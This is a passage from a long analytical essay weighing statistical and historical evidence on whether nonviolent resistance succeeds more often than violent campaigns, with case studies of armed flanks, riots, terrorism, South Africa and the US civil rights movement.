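| 1 | 141 | 0.91 (0.49) | 2.5 | Yes | At 10% only |
| 2 | 153 | 0.52 (0.43) | 1.7 | Yes | No |
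| 3 | 163 | 0.43 (0.43) | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 323 | 1.09 (0.25) | 3.0 | No | At 1% |
| 5 | 323 | 1.26 (0.26) | 3.5 | No | At 1% |
| 6 | 323 | 1.08 (0.28) | 2.9 | No | At 1% |
| 7 | 134 | 0.96 (0.53) | 2.6 | Yes | At 10% only |
| 8 | 134 | 0.43 (0.68) | 1.5 | Yes | No |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. A coefficient is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. The coefficient is well above this threshold in the models that leave out participation, but it isn't significant in any of the five that include it.

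Those five models also use fewer campaigns, because a regression drops every case with a missing value and the number of participants is unknown for many campaigns. The smaller sample does not seem to explain the difference, since the same models remained insignificant when Dworschak ran all eight on the same campaigns.

Model 8 makes the most adjustments. It adjusts for the government's democracy score, power and use of violent repression, the country's population, the campaign's goal and peak participation, and the continent and decade. Its coefficient of 0.43 corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.43, or about 1.5. The 95% interval for the coefficient is 0.43 ± 1.96 × 0.68, or −0.90 to 1.76, which corresponds to odds ratios from about 0.4 to 5.8.

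For a campaign with a 26% chance of success using violence, the central estimate implies a 35% chance without it. But the interval runs from about 12% to 67%, so Model 8 is compatible with nonviolence either halving the chance of success or more than doubling it. The estimate is very imprecise, so it isn't evidence that the method makes no difference. The raw odds ratio of about 3.2 is also well inside the interval.

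In their book, Chenoweth and Stephan printed three stars, the usual sign of significance at the 1% level, beside the coefficient for nonviolence in Models 2, 3 and 8. A reader could easily have missed that the stars came from a joint test, which they disclosed in a footnote saying that nonviolence and participation were "jointly significant". Such a test can succeed because of one variable alone, so it does not show that nonviolence had an effect of its own. In Model 8, participation is strongly significant by itself. A joint test makes some sense if participation is the means by which nonviolence succeeds, but they should not have put its stars beside the coefficient for nonviolence. They also did not use the joint test for Models 1 and 7.

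Dworschak then asked how many overlooked failures it would take to change the result of Model 7, the fullest model with a significant coefficient. He began with 28 failed nonviolent campaigns that were in NAVCO but had dropped out of Model 7 because of missing values. He filled in each campaign's missing values with statistically plausible ones in 50 different ways, which gave him 1,400 possible failures. He drew one at random, added it to the 134 campaigns, reran the regression and repeated the process 10,000 times. He then did the same with two, three, four and five added failures.

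In most of the 10,000 runs, adding one failure was enough to make the coefficient insignificant even at the 10% level. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the coefficient in Model 7 was only just significant to begin with, at a p-value of about 0.07. In the raw figures for these 134 campaigns, 29 of the 50 nonviolent ones succeeded, against 23 of the 84 violent ones. One more nonviolent failure would lower the nonviolent success rate only from 58% to 57%.

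To get a better sense of the uncertainty, Dworschak used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing 134 campaigns at random from the same 134, allowing repeats, and running Model 7 on each sample. The coefficient favoured nonviolence in 93% of the samples, but its 90% and 95% intervals both included zero. When he made nonviolent failures twice as likely to be drawn, to simulate severe undercounting of these failures, the coefficient favoured nonviolence in only 51% of the samples. The existing data therefore lean towards nonviolence, but enough missing nonviolent failures could remove that lean.

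### Whether to adjust for participation

Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolence works largely by attracting more people. If they are right, Models 7 and 8 understate its effectiveness because they adjust for participation.

Leaving participation out of the regression carries the opposite risk, because the estimated effect of nonviolence may then include victories that came from earlier popularity. Participation is probably both a result of the method and a stand-in for earlier support, so Dworschak argues that including it and omitting it both produce bias. Measuring each movement's support before it settled on its methods would be a good solution, but NAVCO has no such measure.

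Leaving out participation raises the coefficient for nonviolence from 0.96 to 1.62 in Model 7 and from 0.43 to 1.34 in Model 8. Both are then significant, Model 7 at the 1% level and Model 8 at the 5% level. Dworschak also estimated that nonviolence raised the chance of success by 20 percentage points in Model 7 and 12 in Model 8 when he adjusted for participation, and by 34 and 26 points when he did not. It also takes more missing cases to overturn the larger estimates. Most simulations still gave a significant result after he added 17 nonviolent failures to Model 7, or seven to Model 8.

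The two estimates are more vulnerable to an unmeasured cause. Dworschak calculated what would happen if some factor outside the model, such as earlier popularity, were as closely related to method and success as the campaign's goal is. Neither estimate would then be significant at 5%, though Model 7's would miss the threshold only narrowly. The calculation shows how strong a hidden factor would need to be, but not that one exists, and Dworschak acknowledges that the true strength of earlier support is unknown.

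I expect earlier popularity to matter at least that much, since it is hard to think of a campaign where it was unimportant.

### The exchange of 2026

In April 2026, Crabtree and Holbein went further, accusing Chenoweth and Stephan of misreporting some results so that the data appeared to support civil resistance when the data did not. They also found that reasonable changes to the models, or a plausible omitted variable, could undo the advantage, which agrees with Dworschak. Their conclusion applies only to the "strong, unconditional advantage" that the book reported. They say they have not shown that nonviolence backfires, and in another version of the paper, *Is Peaceful Resistance Really Better?* (Holbein and Crabtree 2026), they say they have not shown that it fails.

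In the same month, Stephan and Chenoweth issued a two-page erratum to the book and 13 pages of corrected tables, which replaced a list of errors from 2019. They also updated the book's web appendix and added a new file of analysis code. The number of pages may overstate how much changed, since a table may have been reissued to correct only a few significance stars. The web page that carries the corrections still describes nonviolent campaigns as more than twice as effective as violent ones. This matches the raw success rates, but "effective" suggests that nonviolence caused the difference.

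Chenoweth and Stephan defended their conclusion in a working paper dated August 26, 2026, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects* as *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*. Considerable published evidence supports that conclusion. In the three models that use all 323 campaigns, nonviolent campaigns had about three times the odds of success of violent ones. If participation is mainly a result of nonviolence, the fuller models should omit it, and without it they also support the theory. The raw gap in success rates also persisted as the data grew. In *Diplomatic Courier*, an international affairs magazine, Chenoweth put the success rates for 1900 to 2015 at about 50% for nonviolent campaigns and 25% for violent ones.

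Some support comes from outside NAVCO. *The Pillars of Protest* (Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen, 2024) drew on new data and concluded that mass movements are more likely to succeed with nonviolent strategies, large numbers and broad coalitions. *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (Stockholm University, 2026) describes a study led by Ilker Kalin, which found that nonviolent movements also tend to succeed more quickly. Comparing speed has its own selection problem, because a government that is already collapsing may fall to an unarmed crowd before anyone has time to form an army. Kalin's finding also suggests that NAVCO's rule of counting unfinished campaigns as failures biased its comparison against armed campaigns.

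The critics can accept nearly all of this evidence and still object that none of it shows what would have happened if the same movements had used the other method. Chenoweth and Stephan's defenders can reply that nobody has identified a hidden factor that would explain the gap. More regressions on the same few hundred campaigns are unlikely to settle the dispute, because the missing information is about what movements were like before they chose a method.

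Even if the critics are right, the data give no reason to prefer violence. Chenoweth and Stephan (2016) wrote in The Washington Post that where nonviolent campaigns had failed, there was no good systematic evidence that violent ones would have done better. Dworschak thinks his results may at most suggest that the two methods are equally effective. In that case, an armed campaign would kill people without being more likely to succeed.

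### The fall in success since 2010

A success rate for the whole twentieth century may be a poor guide to the present. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen from over 65% in the 1990s to 34% after 2010. The Nonviolent Action Lab, Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, says that mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated in about 90% of cases since 2010. These figures evidently cover different groups of movements or rely on different definitions of defeat, so they should not be combined.

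Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time?*, tested whether the change could be due to chance. They used a separate list of campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, covering 1900 to 2019, and asked whether mass mobilisation made an autocracy more likely to become a democracy. They let the effect vary from year to year, whereas most earlier studies had estimated a single effect for the whole period. They found no detectable effect before the 1980s. A clear positive effect emerged in the early 1980s, peaked in the late 1990s and disappeared after the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in the Middle East and North Africa in late 2010.

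The years before 1980 differed from those after 2010, though. For most of the twentieth century, mass protest made rulers more likely to fall, even if what followed was often another dictatorship. In Ethiopia in 1974, strikes and demonstrations helped bring down Emperor Haile Selassie, and a military regime took his place. Since the Arab Spring, protest has no longer been reliably associated with the fall of the ruler. In *Mass protests that led to regime change had their heyday*, Rudolfsen and Dahl cite Belarus, Iran and Togo as governments that survived large protests.

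The trend does not depend on one or two cases. According to Rudolfsen and Dahl, the decline would be substantially smaller only if about ten unsuccessful campaigns after 2010 had produced democracies, and the earlier peak would flatten only if more than 20 successful campaigns had failed.

The decline has been harder to explain than to measure. Rudolfsen and Dahl found that campaign size, the diversity of participants, leadership and the amount of state repression did not rise and fall with campaigns' effectiveness, though they admit that their measures are crude. Other explanations remain open. Movements may rely too much on social media and big demonstrations and do too little of the slow organising that sustains a strike. Governments can use new technology to identify and arrest key organisers without shooting into crowds. Western countries put less pressure on autocrats than they did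 after the Cold War, and autocrats now help one another with money, technology and diplomatic support.

Some of the advantage of nonviolent campaigns over earlier armed campaigns may have come from their timing. Nonviolent campaigns became more common over time, so many took place in years when the international climate was unusually favourable to protesters. Model 8, which adjusts for decade and continent, gives a smaller coefficient than Model 7, as one would expect if timing contributed, but both estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

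The decline may not be permanent. Dahl and colleagues' data end in 2019, and Rudolfsen and Dahl point to later victories, including the student protests that forced Sheikh Hasina from power in Bangladesh.

The decline in nonviolent success would favour armed struggle only if armed campaigns had done better in the same years. Holmberg (2023), in *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*, reports that the gap between the two methods has shrunk since the 1990s, but this could happen without armed campaigns improving if the nonviolent rate fell further. A nonviolent success rate of 34% would still be above the 26% that violent campaigns achieved between 1900 and 2006, though that older average does not cover the years since 2010. The evidence on democracy is less favourable to armed struggle. Dahl and colleagues cite several studies as showing little sign that armed movements make a transition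 to democracy more likely. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy worldwide, associates violent mass movements with changes such as self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes greater power.

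## Armed wings, riots and terrorism beside unarmed uprisings

Of the 106 NAVCO campaigns that relied mainly on civil resistance, 48 took place while an armed group was fighting the same government. Chenoweth and Stephan's comparison counts all 106 as nonviolent, so it doesn't show whether the 48 would have done better without the armed groups. Studies of that question have found little sign that armed groups help. Some studies report gains from riots and terrorism, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears.

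### Armed groups

Chenoweth and Schock distinguished armed groups that grew out of the campaign, such as the armed wing of South Africa's African National Congress (ANC), from separate insurgencies that shared its opponent, such as the communist guerrillas in the Philippines. They found the separate insurgencies in published lists of wars. They counted a group inside the campaign as a violent flank only if it had killed someone on the opposing side, so a campaign whose supporters rioted every week without killing anyone could count as having no violent flank.

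| Armed group | Campaigns | Full successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 | 60% |
| Separate from the campaign | 19 | 10 | 53% |
| From within the campaign | 29 | 12 | 41% |

Chenoweth and Schock call the gap between the first and last rows statistically significant, but its p-value is 0.094, which passes only the lenient 10% threshold. In their ten regressions with different adjustments, the coefficient for an armed flank was always negative but never statistically significant. In the simplest model it was −0.587, with a standard error of 0.449. For a campaign with a 60% chance of success on its own, that implies a 46% chance with an armed flank, and the 95% interval runs from 26% to 67%. The estimate is therefore compatible with a large drop in the chance of success or a modest rise. Chenoweth and Schock conclude that unarmed campaigns often succeed despite violent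 flanks and rarely because of them. The 22 campaigns that succeeded with an armed group nearby support the first claim, but these regressions cannot establish the second.

Their evidence of indirect harm is somewhat stronger. In 61 campaigns with usable figures, peak participation averaged about 50,000 in those with armed flanks and about 100,000 in those without, after adjusting for the country's population. The regression behind these averages implies a larger gap, since its coefficient of −1.08, apparently on a natural-log scale, corresponds to about a third as many participants rather than half. In another of their models, each unit of log participation raised the log-odds of success by 0.362. Multiplying the two coefficients gives a fall of 0.39 in the log-odds, enough to reduce a 60% chance of success to about 50%. Lower turnout could therefore account for most of the harm estimated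 in the simplest model, but only if the armed groups caused the low turnout and not the reverse.

Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, used a later version of NAVCO and found that a radical flank made state repression more likely and harsher. Fewer people mobilised after the repression, as the theory of indirect harm predicts. Yet campaigns with radical flanks did not necessarily make less progress towards their goals. The two studies draw on overlapping data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Governments may also repress hardest when a campaign is close to winning, which would hide some of the damage repression does.

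Chenoweth and Schock examined four campaigns to see how the effects might arise. In each, the armed group either existed beforehand or appeared when participation was at its peak, so low turnout could not have produced it. They looked for four ways the group might have helped and four ways it might have hurt. They found no clear evidence in any of the campaigns that armed groups protected unarmed protesters from the state or created the crisis that the moderates then exploited. The government responded with widespread repression in all four.

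In the Philippines, the guerrillas probably helped Corazon Aquino's movement in one way. Wealthy Filipinos and the American government feared a communist revolution, so she became an attractive alternative to both the guerrillas and Marcos. But Marcos also used the guerrillas to justify repressing everyone, and Chenoweth and Schock judge that the effects may have cancelled out. The two movements were clearly separate, so the Catholic Church could support Aquino's while condemning the guerrillas.

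Burma's armed rebels were separate from the protesters too, fighting in remote regions while the protests took place in the cities. The generals still cited the insurgencies to justify shooting demonstrators. The regime also had few foreign backers who might have switched to the opposition, as the United States did in the Philippines. Chenoweth and Schock call the net effect weakly negative, partly because some young people left unarmed protest to join the rebels. But they left after the army had crushed the uprising, so their departure can't have caused its defeat.

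### Riots

Large movements are more likely both to win and to include some violence, which can make riots look more effective than they are. If each marcher independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a violent clash, the chance of at least one clash would be about 5% for a march of 5,000 and over 99% for a march of 500,000.

This is a problem for Kadivar and Ketchley (2018), whose *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* makes the best-known case that unarmed violence can help. They define unarmed violence as damage that groups of civilians do to people or property without firearms or explosives, and they argue, as Anisin does, that it should be classed as neither armed nor nonviolent. Using Reuters reports, they counted protest events each month in 103 countries that were not full democracies between 1990 and 2004. Their outcome was political liberalisation, defined as a rise of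 at least three points on a democracy scale from −10 to 10. A country can still be far from democratic after such a rise.

An increase of one standard deviation in riots during one month was associated with an 8% higher rate of liberalisation in the next. This is a small effect, since an 8% increase would raise the rate from about 67 liberalisations per 10,000 country-months (88 in 13,060) to about 73. The increase was 13% for property damage and graffiti, 15% for picketing and 19% for demonstrations. Months with many riots also tended to have many peaceful protests. When Kadivar and Ketchley put unarmed violence and nonviolent protest into the same model, the estimate for unarmed violence remained positive but was no longer significant (p = 0.24). The riots may have helped, or they may have been a sign of how much protest was going on. The riot count also includes prison uprisings and football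 riots, which presumably had little to do with democracy.

Kadivar and Ketchley also found no sign that riots led to losses of democracy, but their data included only 20 such losses, so they could easily have missed an effect. Other studies disagree with each other. Kadivar and Ketchley report that Teorell found no effect of riots on democratisation and that Ulfelder found riots made military dictatorships less likely to break down, though both used annual data from a single newspaper. Onursal, Hobbs and Wells (2024), in *Violence, what is it good for?*, found that governments in 119 countries from 1990 to 2019 made more concessions in years with more riotous protests. They argue that repeated riots exhaust a government's resources and its will to hold out, and that the strength of the relationship depends on how democratic the country is.

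Egypt in 2011 is a more convincing example of riots helping peaceful protesters. While crowds gathered in Cairo's Tahrir Square, residents elsewhere attacked police stations, most often in districts where slain protesters had lived. They burned between a quarter and a third of the country's stations. On January 28 commanders ordered the overwhelmed police off the streets, and protesters occupied the squares. Over the following Fridays the crowds grew and fewer protesters died. Where nobody had attacked the police, officers stayed on the streets and kept repressing protests. The army abandoned President Hosni Mubarak on February 11, but a coup ended the democratic opening two years later.

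The Egyptian attacks diverted the police from unarmed protesters, which the armed groups in Chenoweth and Schock's four cases did not do. Egypt's army did not step in to defend the police, and that probably mattered. The same attacks might have led to a massacre under a government whose soldiers were willing to fire on crowds.

Kadivar and Ketchley also searched news reports on democratic transitions between 1980 and 2010. Unarmed movements took part in 43, and in 30 of those some of their supporters threw stones, fought the police or destroyed property. Several of these 30 are famous as victories for nonviolence. In Serbia, where police had refused to fire on the crowd, protesters stormed the parliament and set fire to the state television station. In *Riots as Civil Resistance*, Case (2018) likewise argues that riots and nonviolent action often occur in the same movements. Movements can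 evidently succeed even when some supporters use unarmed violence. But a list of successful transitions leaves out the movements that rioted and lost, so it can't show whether rioting improved the odds.

### Terrorism

Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019) argue in *Better the Devil You Know?* that terrorism can help a peaceful movement with the same goals if the movement has a strong central organisation, although one might expect bombings to hurt it through guilt by association. A few attacks cannot defeat a government, but they may be the start of an insurgency. Indiscriminate repression could drive more people to the bombers, and rewarding the bombers would set a dangerous precedent. A deal with the moderates avoids both risks, provided that their leaders can keep supporters from joining the violent groups.

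To test this, Belgioioso and colleagues used 307 annual observations of mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006. They counted terrorism as systematic if groups with the same political goals carried out at least three attacks in a year, and they checked that the attacks preceded any concessions. They then looked at whether campaigns made substantial gains, such as the opening of negotiations, a change of policy or complete victory. Campaigns made such gains in 46% of the years with systematic terrorism and 36% of the years without it.

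The difference was much larger among campaigns with a hierarchical structure and centralised leadership. The coefficients come from a probit model and are hard to interpret directly, so the table below applies them to a hypothetical campaign that, with neither terrorism nor a central hierarchy, has a 37% chance of a substantial gain in a given year.

| Campaign's organisation | No systematic terrorism | Systematic terrorism |
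|---|---|---|
| No central hierarchy | 37% | 40% |
| Central hierarchy | 22% | 84% |

A rise from 22% to 84% is too large to take at face value. Belgioioso and colleagues had about 93 campaign-years with terrorism and 94 with a hierarchy. If the two occurred independently, only about 29 campaign-years would have had both, some from the same campaign. They adjusted for campaign size and the severity of repression, but a campaign with a strong hierarchy may have had other advantages they couldn't measure, such as a leader whom the government already trusted.

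Their case studies are also open to dispute. In Thailand in 2006, after mass rallies and a few attacks, Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra called new elections and said that "ill-intentioned people" wanted to provoke violence. This fits the theory, but a prime minister in trouble has reason to blame extremists rather than admit that the crowds have beaten him. In Albania in 1990, the supposed terrorism included the lynching of police officers and attacks on public buildings, which sounds more like a riot. The third case, Sri Lanka in the 1970s, shows what can happen to moderates without a strong organisation. The leaders of the peaceful Tamil movement could not keep their supporters, and the Tamil Tigers displaced them and fought a civil war, which they lost in 2009.

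Belgioioso and colleagues found no comparable effect for riots, whether or not the campaign had a hierarchy. They think this is because a riot doesn't threaten a government with organised war. A moderate leader also has less to offer after a riot, since nobody commands the rioters or can promise they will stop. A riot can overwhelm the police for a few days, as in Egypt, and may draw in bystanders angry about repression. An established armed group poses a lasting threat, but it also gives the government a standing excuse to treat every demonstrator as an enemy. Bombings need few people and little equipment, so they reveal less about how much support a cause has. They also tend to kill civilians, which affects how people interpret the bombers' aims.

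In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) examined all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 and identified 42 policy objectives among them. The groups had achieved three of these objectives (7%). Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets systematically failed, whatever kind of objective they had.

Like Stephan and Chenoweth, Abrahms argues that people infer a group's aims from its methods. An openDemocracy article based on his study gives the example of al-Qaida, which said it wanted American forces out of the Persian Gulf. Most Americans took the September 11, 2001 attacks as evidence that it wanted to kill them and destroy their way of life. A government has little reason to offer concessions to an enemy it thinks no concession will satisfy. When insurgents attack soldiers, by contrast, the government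 is more likely to conclude that the attackers object to a policy, which it can change.

The low success rate of the 28 groups is hard to interpret without a comparison, because peaceful groups with equally ambitious aims might have achieved even fewer of them. The sample also excludes any group that had won and disbanded in the 1990s, since it would not have been on the American list. Kydd and Walter (2006) give a more favourable account of terrorism's effectiveness, pointing to concessions such as the withdrawal of Philippine troops from Iraq to free a hostage. Such a concession may be worth a great deal to the kidnappers even if they never achieve their larger goals.

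Later tests compared violent groups with one another. Abrahms, in *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (2012), studied 125 violent campaigns and found that attacking civilian targets was significantly less effective than attacking military ones. Page Fortna, in *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), compared rebel groups in civil wars and concluded that those using terrorism were less likely to achieve their political goals, although their wars tended to last longer. Terrorism may therefore help an organisation survive without helping its cause. Fortna found no advantage to terrorism even after accounting for the possibility that weak groups choose it because they are already losing.

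These results don't contradict Belgioioso and colleagues, who measured whether the peaceful movement gained, not whether the terrorists did. A government might refuse the terrorists everything and still settle with the moderates, but only if it can tell them apart. If the public thinks the whole movement shares the terrorists' aims, Abrahms's explanation predicts that the moderates will suffer too.

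### South Africa

The ANC, the usual example of a movement that won with an armed wing, relied on civil resistance for most of the 1950s. In the Defiance Campaign of 1952, volunteers deliberately broke apartheid laws, and the ANC's membership rose from about 7,000 to 100,000. That October, riots broke out in several cities, and both police and rioters killed people. The organisers condemned the violence, but the government used it to justify harsher penalties for civil disobedience, and the campaign ended the following April.

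In March 1960 the Pan-Africanist Congress, which had broken away from the African National Congress (ANC), called on people to defy the pass laws, which controlled where non-white South Africans could live and travel. Police at Sharpeville killed 69 of the protesters, and the government banned both organisations. ANC leaders concluded that they would have to use violence or lose their followers to more militant rivals. In December 1961 their new armed wing, Umkhonto we Sizwe ("Spear of the Nation"), began a campaign of sabotage. By 1964 its leaders were serving life sentences and civil resistance had stopped. The ANC hardly operated inside the country for more than a decade.

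Chenoweth and Schock see this as a strongly negative effect of violence, but the timing supports only part of that judgement. The government had shot peaceful protesters and banned the ANC before the armed wing existed, so the sabotage can't explain why open protest had become so dangerous. The sabotage helps explain why the government felt free to go further and why there was so little outrage when it did.

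Mass protest returned in 1976, when students in Soweto marched against compulsory teaching in Afrikaans and police killed at least 176 of them. This time repression backfired, as the United Nations Security Council condemned the killings, white students marched in protest, and support for sanctions grew. The ANC changed its strategy after its leaders visited Vietnam in 1979 and learned how much the communists there had relied on unarmed political organisation. From then on, the armed wing's main purpose was to raise the ANC's standing and attract a mass following, since it had no prospect of defeating the South African army.

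The campaign that did most to end apartheid began in 1983 with the United Democratic Front, which coordinated hundreds of local organisations. Residents boycotted white-owned businesses and made the townships ungovernable, while black workers went on strike. When the government banned rallies or arrested leaders, the movement switched to boycotts and stayaways, which were harder to break up. When the government repressed the Front, the trade union federation COSATU took the lead. Foreign governments tightened sanctions and investors withdrew their money, so many business leaders began to want reform. In 1990 the government legalised the ANC and released Nelson Mandela. After four years of negotiations, South Africa held its first election in which adults of every race could vote.

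Historians disagree about how much the armed wing contributed. Tom Lodge, Gay Seidman and John Braithwaite see armed and unarmed struggle as complementary. The attacks raised morale, and in Seidman's account armed activists built underground networks that later carried resources to the townships. Howard Barrell and Stephen Zunes give far more credit to strikes, unarmed resistance and capital flight. Both sides of the wider debate cite Elisabeth Wood's research. Chenoweth and Schock use it to show the importance of strikes, while Kadivar and Ketchley use it to show that violent and unruly tactics threatened the economic elite. Both readings may be right, because riots and strikes can both make a factory unprofitable.

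Chenoweth and Schock judge that the armed wing had a weakly positive effect in this period. They think the movement kept its support among white South Africans and foreign governments partly because the armed wing mostly attacked installations instead of white civilians. There were serious exceptions, such as the car bomb that killed 19 people in Pretoria in May 1983. In the townships, militants also murdered black people whom they accused of collaborating, often by burning them alive. Chenoweth and Schock point out that these killings may have driven away supporters, in numbers no historian can count. They also accept that the unarmed campaign might have failed without the armed one, though this can't be tested either.

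## The American civil rights movement in the 1960s

The American civil rights groups that Haines studied wanted new laws from the existing government, whereas South Africa's ANC wanted to end a whole system of government. In the 1980s, Haines argued that black radicals had helped the movement's moderates win both funding and legislation. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), however, the political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that the riots after Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968 probably caused the Democrats to lose that year's presidential election. Both may be right, since Haines studied mainly donors and officials, while Wasow studied voters.

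### How radicals came to look moderate

Haines (1988), in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, ranked seven organisations. The table lists them from the most moderate to the most radical.

| Organisation | Main work in the early 1960s |
|---|---|
| National Urban League | Job placement and talks with employers |
| National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) | Lawsuits and lobbying |
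| Legal Defense and Educational Fund | Lawsuits |
| Southern Regional Council | Research on race in the South |
| Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), led by King | Marches and boycotts |
| Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) | Sit-ins and Freedom Rides |
| Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) | Sit-ins and voter registration |

None of the seven used violence in the early 1960s. A radical then was someone who sat at a whites-only lunch counter or joined a Freedom Ride, on which black and white passengers rode together through the segregated South.

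Even the NAACP had once seemed radical, and in 1956 Alabama barred it from operating in the state. Haines argued that white people came to support the NAACP and similar groups because more radical alternatives had appeared. This change in reputation is central to his thesis, as Morgan (1990) explains in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book.

King himself contrasted nonviolent protest with a more radical alternative. In his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, he warned white clergymen that if they rejected nonviolent protest, millions of black Americans would turn to black nationalism. The alternative was more visible by 1966, when SNCC's new chairman, Stokely Carmichael, popularised the slogan "Black Power", SNCC and CORE moved away from strict nonviolence, and the newly founded Black Panther Party carried guns in public. Beside them King looked like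 a moderate, although his own demands were growing. But the contrast did not make him popular, and his standing in Gallup's polls fell sharply between 1965 and 1966.

### Haines on donations

Haines measured the flank effect by what he called exogenous income, the money that organisations received from outside supporters. The supporters were individuals, churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations, social and fraternal groups, and the government. He counted a rise in the moderates' outside income as a positive effect and a fall as a negative one.

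According to Morgan, Haines found that the moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957 on, and that the movement's total outside income rose sharply during the 1960s. After 1965, when riots became frequent and Black Power emerged, SNCC and CORE generally lost income while the moderates did not. Haines inferred that the radicals had increased the moderates' income by making them the more acceptable choice.

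The income data are poor, because Haines had to estimate 46% of the figures or leave them blank. Morgan also objects that he cites the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers as radicals who made the moderates more acceptable, but includes neither in the income analysis. She suggests that reliable figures for them may not exist. The sociologist J. Craig Jenkins praised Haines for showing "beyond a doubt" that radicalism had helped the movement on balance, which is far too confident given so many gaps in the data.

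Foundations gave civil rights groups less than their later reputation might suggest. Sean Dobson estimates, according to Inside Philanthropy, that the four leading foundation funders of these groups gave $4 million in all, most of it after 1961.

Donors may also have responded to events rather than to radicals. News of a church bombing or a police attack on marchers could have raised money for every civil rights group, including the moderates, even without a radical flank. The rise that began in 1957 is especially hard to attribute to black violence, because it started years before the major riots.

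The Voter Education Project, a large project that passed foundation money to activists registering black voters in the South, shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. HistPhil's *Poll Power, Money Power* (2019) describes the private meetings between July 1961 and March 1962 at which philanthropists, Justice Department officials and movement leaders created it. Riots can't explain a project planned in 1961, but the Freedom Rides might, since they had begun that May and the Justice Department preferred voter registration to confrontations at bus stations. This would be a flank effect caused by nonviolent disruption. But James Farmer, whose organisation CORE had started the Freedom Rides, attended the meetings alongside the Urban League's Whitney Young, so the project did not simply reward the moderates at the radicals' expense.

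The Ford Foundation's grants fit Haines's account better. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that Ford's largest civil rights grants in the late 1960s went to the Urban League and the NAACP, and that one of its programme officers described its approach as favouring "rational" action. Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement* adds that a programme officer named Edley visited SCLC, CORE and SNCC and had an unfavourable view of funding any of them. Ford evidently compared moderates with radicals and chose the moderates. This doesn't show that it would have given the Urban League less if SNCC had never existed, since a cautious foundation might have preferred an established organisation with accountants and a national office anyway.

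Part of the moderates' gain could also have come from donors who abandoned SNCC and CORE, but not all of it, because the movement's total income grew as well. The timing of the moderates' later gains is consistent with *Waves of Contention*, where Robnett and colleagues conclude that moderates benefit from distancing themselves from radicals after a movement has won concessions or passed its peak. Roy Wilkins, who led the NAACP, publicly denounced Black Power in 1966.

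More money did not reliably produce more legislation. The moderate groups' income was still rising in 1966, when a new civil rights bill died in the Senate. Donations did pay for lawsuits and voter registration, which could change policy, though more slowly. Donations could also change what an organisation worked on. Francis, in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), attributes an earlier shift in the NAACP's agenda to the influence of its biggest funder, the Garland Fund. If a donor pays a group to pursue different goals, higher income is a doubtful measure of the movement's success.

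### The laws of 1964 and 1965

In 1959 there was little reason to expect a strong civil rights law. NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023) describes how southern Democrats who chaired Senate committees had killed earlier bills, usually without a vote, or accepted them only with crippling amendments, as in 1957. Southern Democrats could also filibuster any serious bill that reached the Senate floor.

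In 1964 and 1965 Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, the Economic Opportunity Act, the Elementary and Secondary Education Act and the Voting Rights Act. Haines argued that officials faced a racial crisis in which many black Americans seemed to be losing patience with gradual, legal methods. Given a choice between radical and moderate demands, officials met the moderate ones, which the NAACP and the Urban League had long been making.

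Events in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 give this argument some support. SCLC led marches and sit-ins there against segregation, and police turned dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators, many of them children. The city's business leaders agreed to a settlement on May 10. The following night, bombs exploded at the motel where King had been staying and at his brother's house, and black residents rioted. A month later President Kennedy announced that he would propose a civil rights bill, and warned that protests in the streets were creating tensions and threatening violence. Congress passed the bill in 1964, after Kennedy's assassination.

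The riot may have helped persuade Kennedy to act, but it can't have caused the local settlement, which came before it. By then the confrontation had been on the front pages for a week. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. Nobody can isolate the riot's contribution, because peaceful marches, police brutality, white bombings and a black riot all happened within a few days.

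Most of the decade's black unrest came too late to have caused the Civil Rights Act or the Voting Rights Act. The Harlem riot of 1964 started two weeks after President Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act, and the Watts riot in Los Angeles started five days after he signed the Voting Rights Act in August 1965. The Black Panther Party was founded in October 1966. Fear of future violence could still have influenced Congress, but by 1965 the radicals who had done most to create a crisis had broken the law without hurting anyone.

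A statistical study supports a broader version of Haines's idea. Olzak and Ryo, in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, found that the movement was more likely to obtain a desired policy when black civil rights organisations used a wider variety of tactics. That variety need not include violence, though, since a movement can combine lawsuits, boycotts and sit-ins.

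### What newspapers reported

Wasow argues that civil rights protests affected white opinion largely through the press, because few white Americans saw one in person. Activists could influence the coverage by choosing where to protest and how to behave. Movement leaders chose Birmingham, and later Selma, partly because they expected hot-tempered local police chiefs to overreact in front of the cameras.

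This strategy depended on the protesters remaining nonviolent. In Albany, Georgia, in 1962, Police Chief Laurie Pritchett restrained his officers. When some people in a crowd threw bricks and bottles at the police, *The New York Times* put "2,000 angry Negroes" on its front page. King suspended the protests and declared a day of penance.

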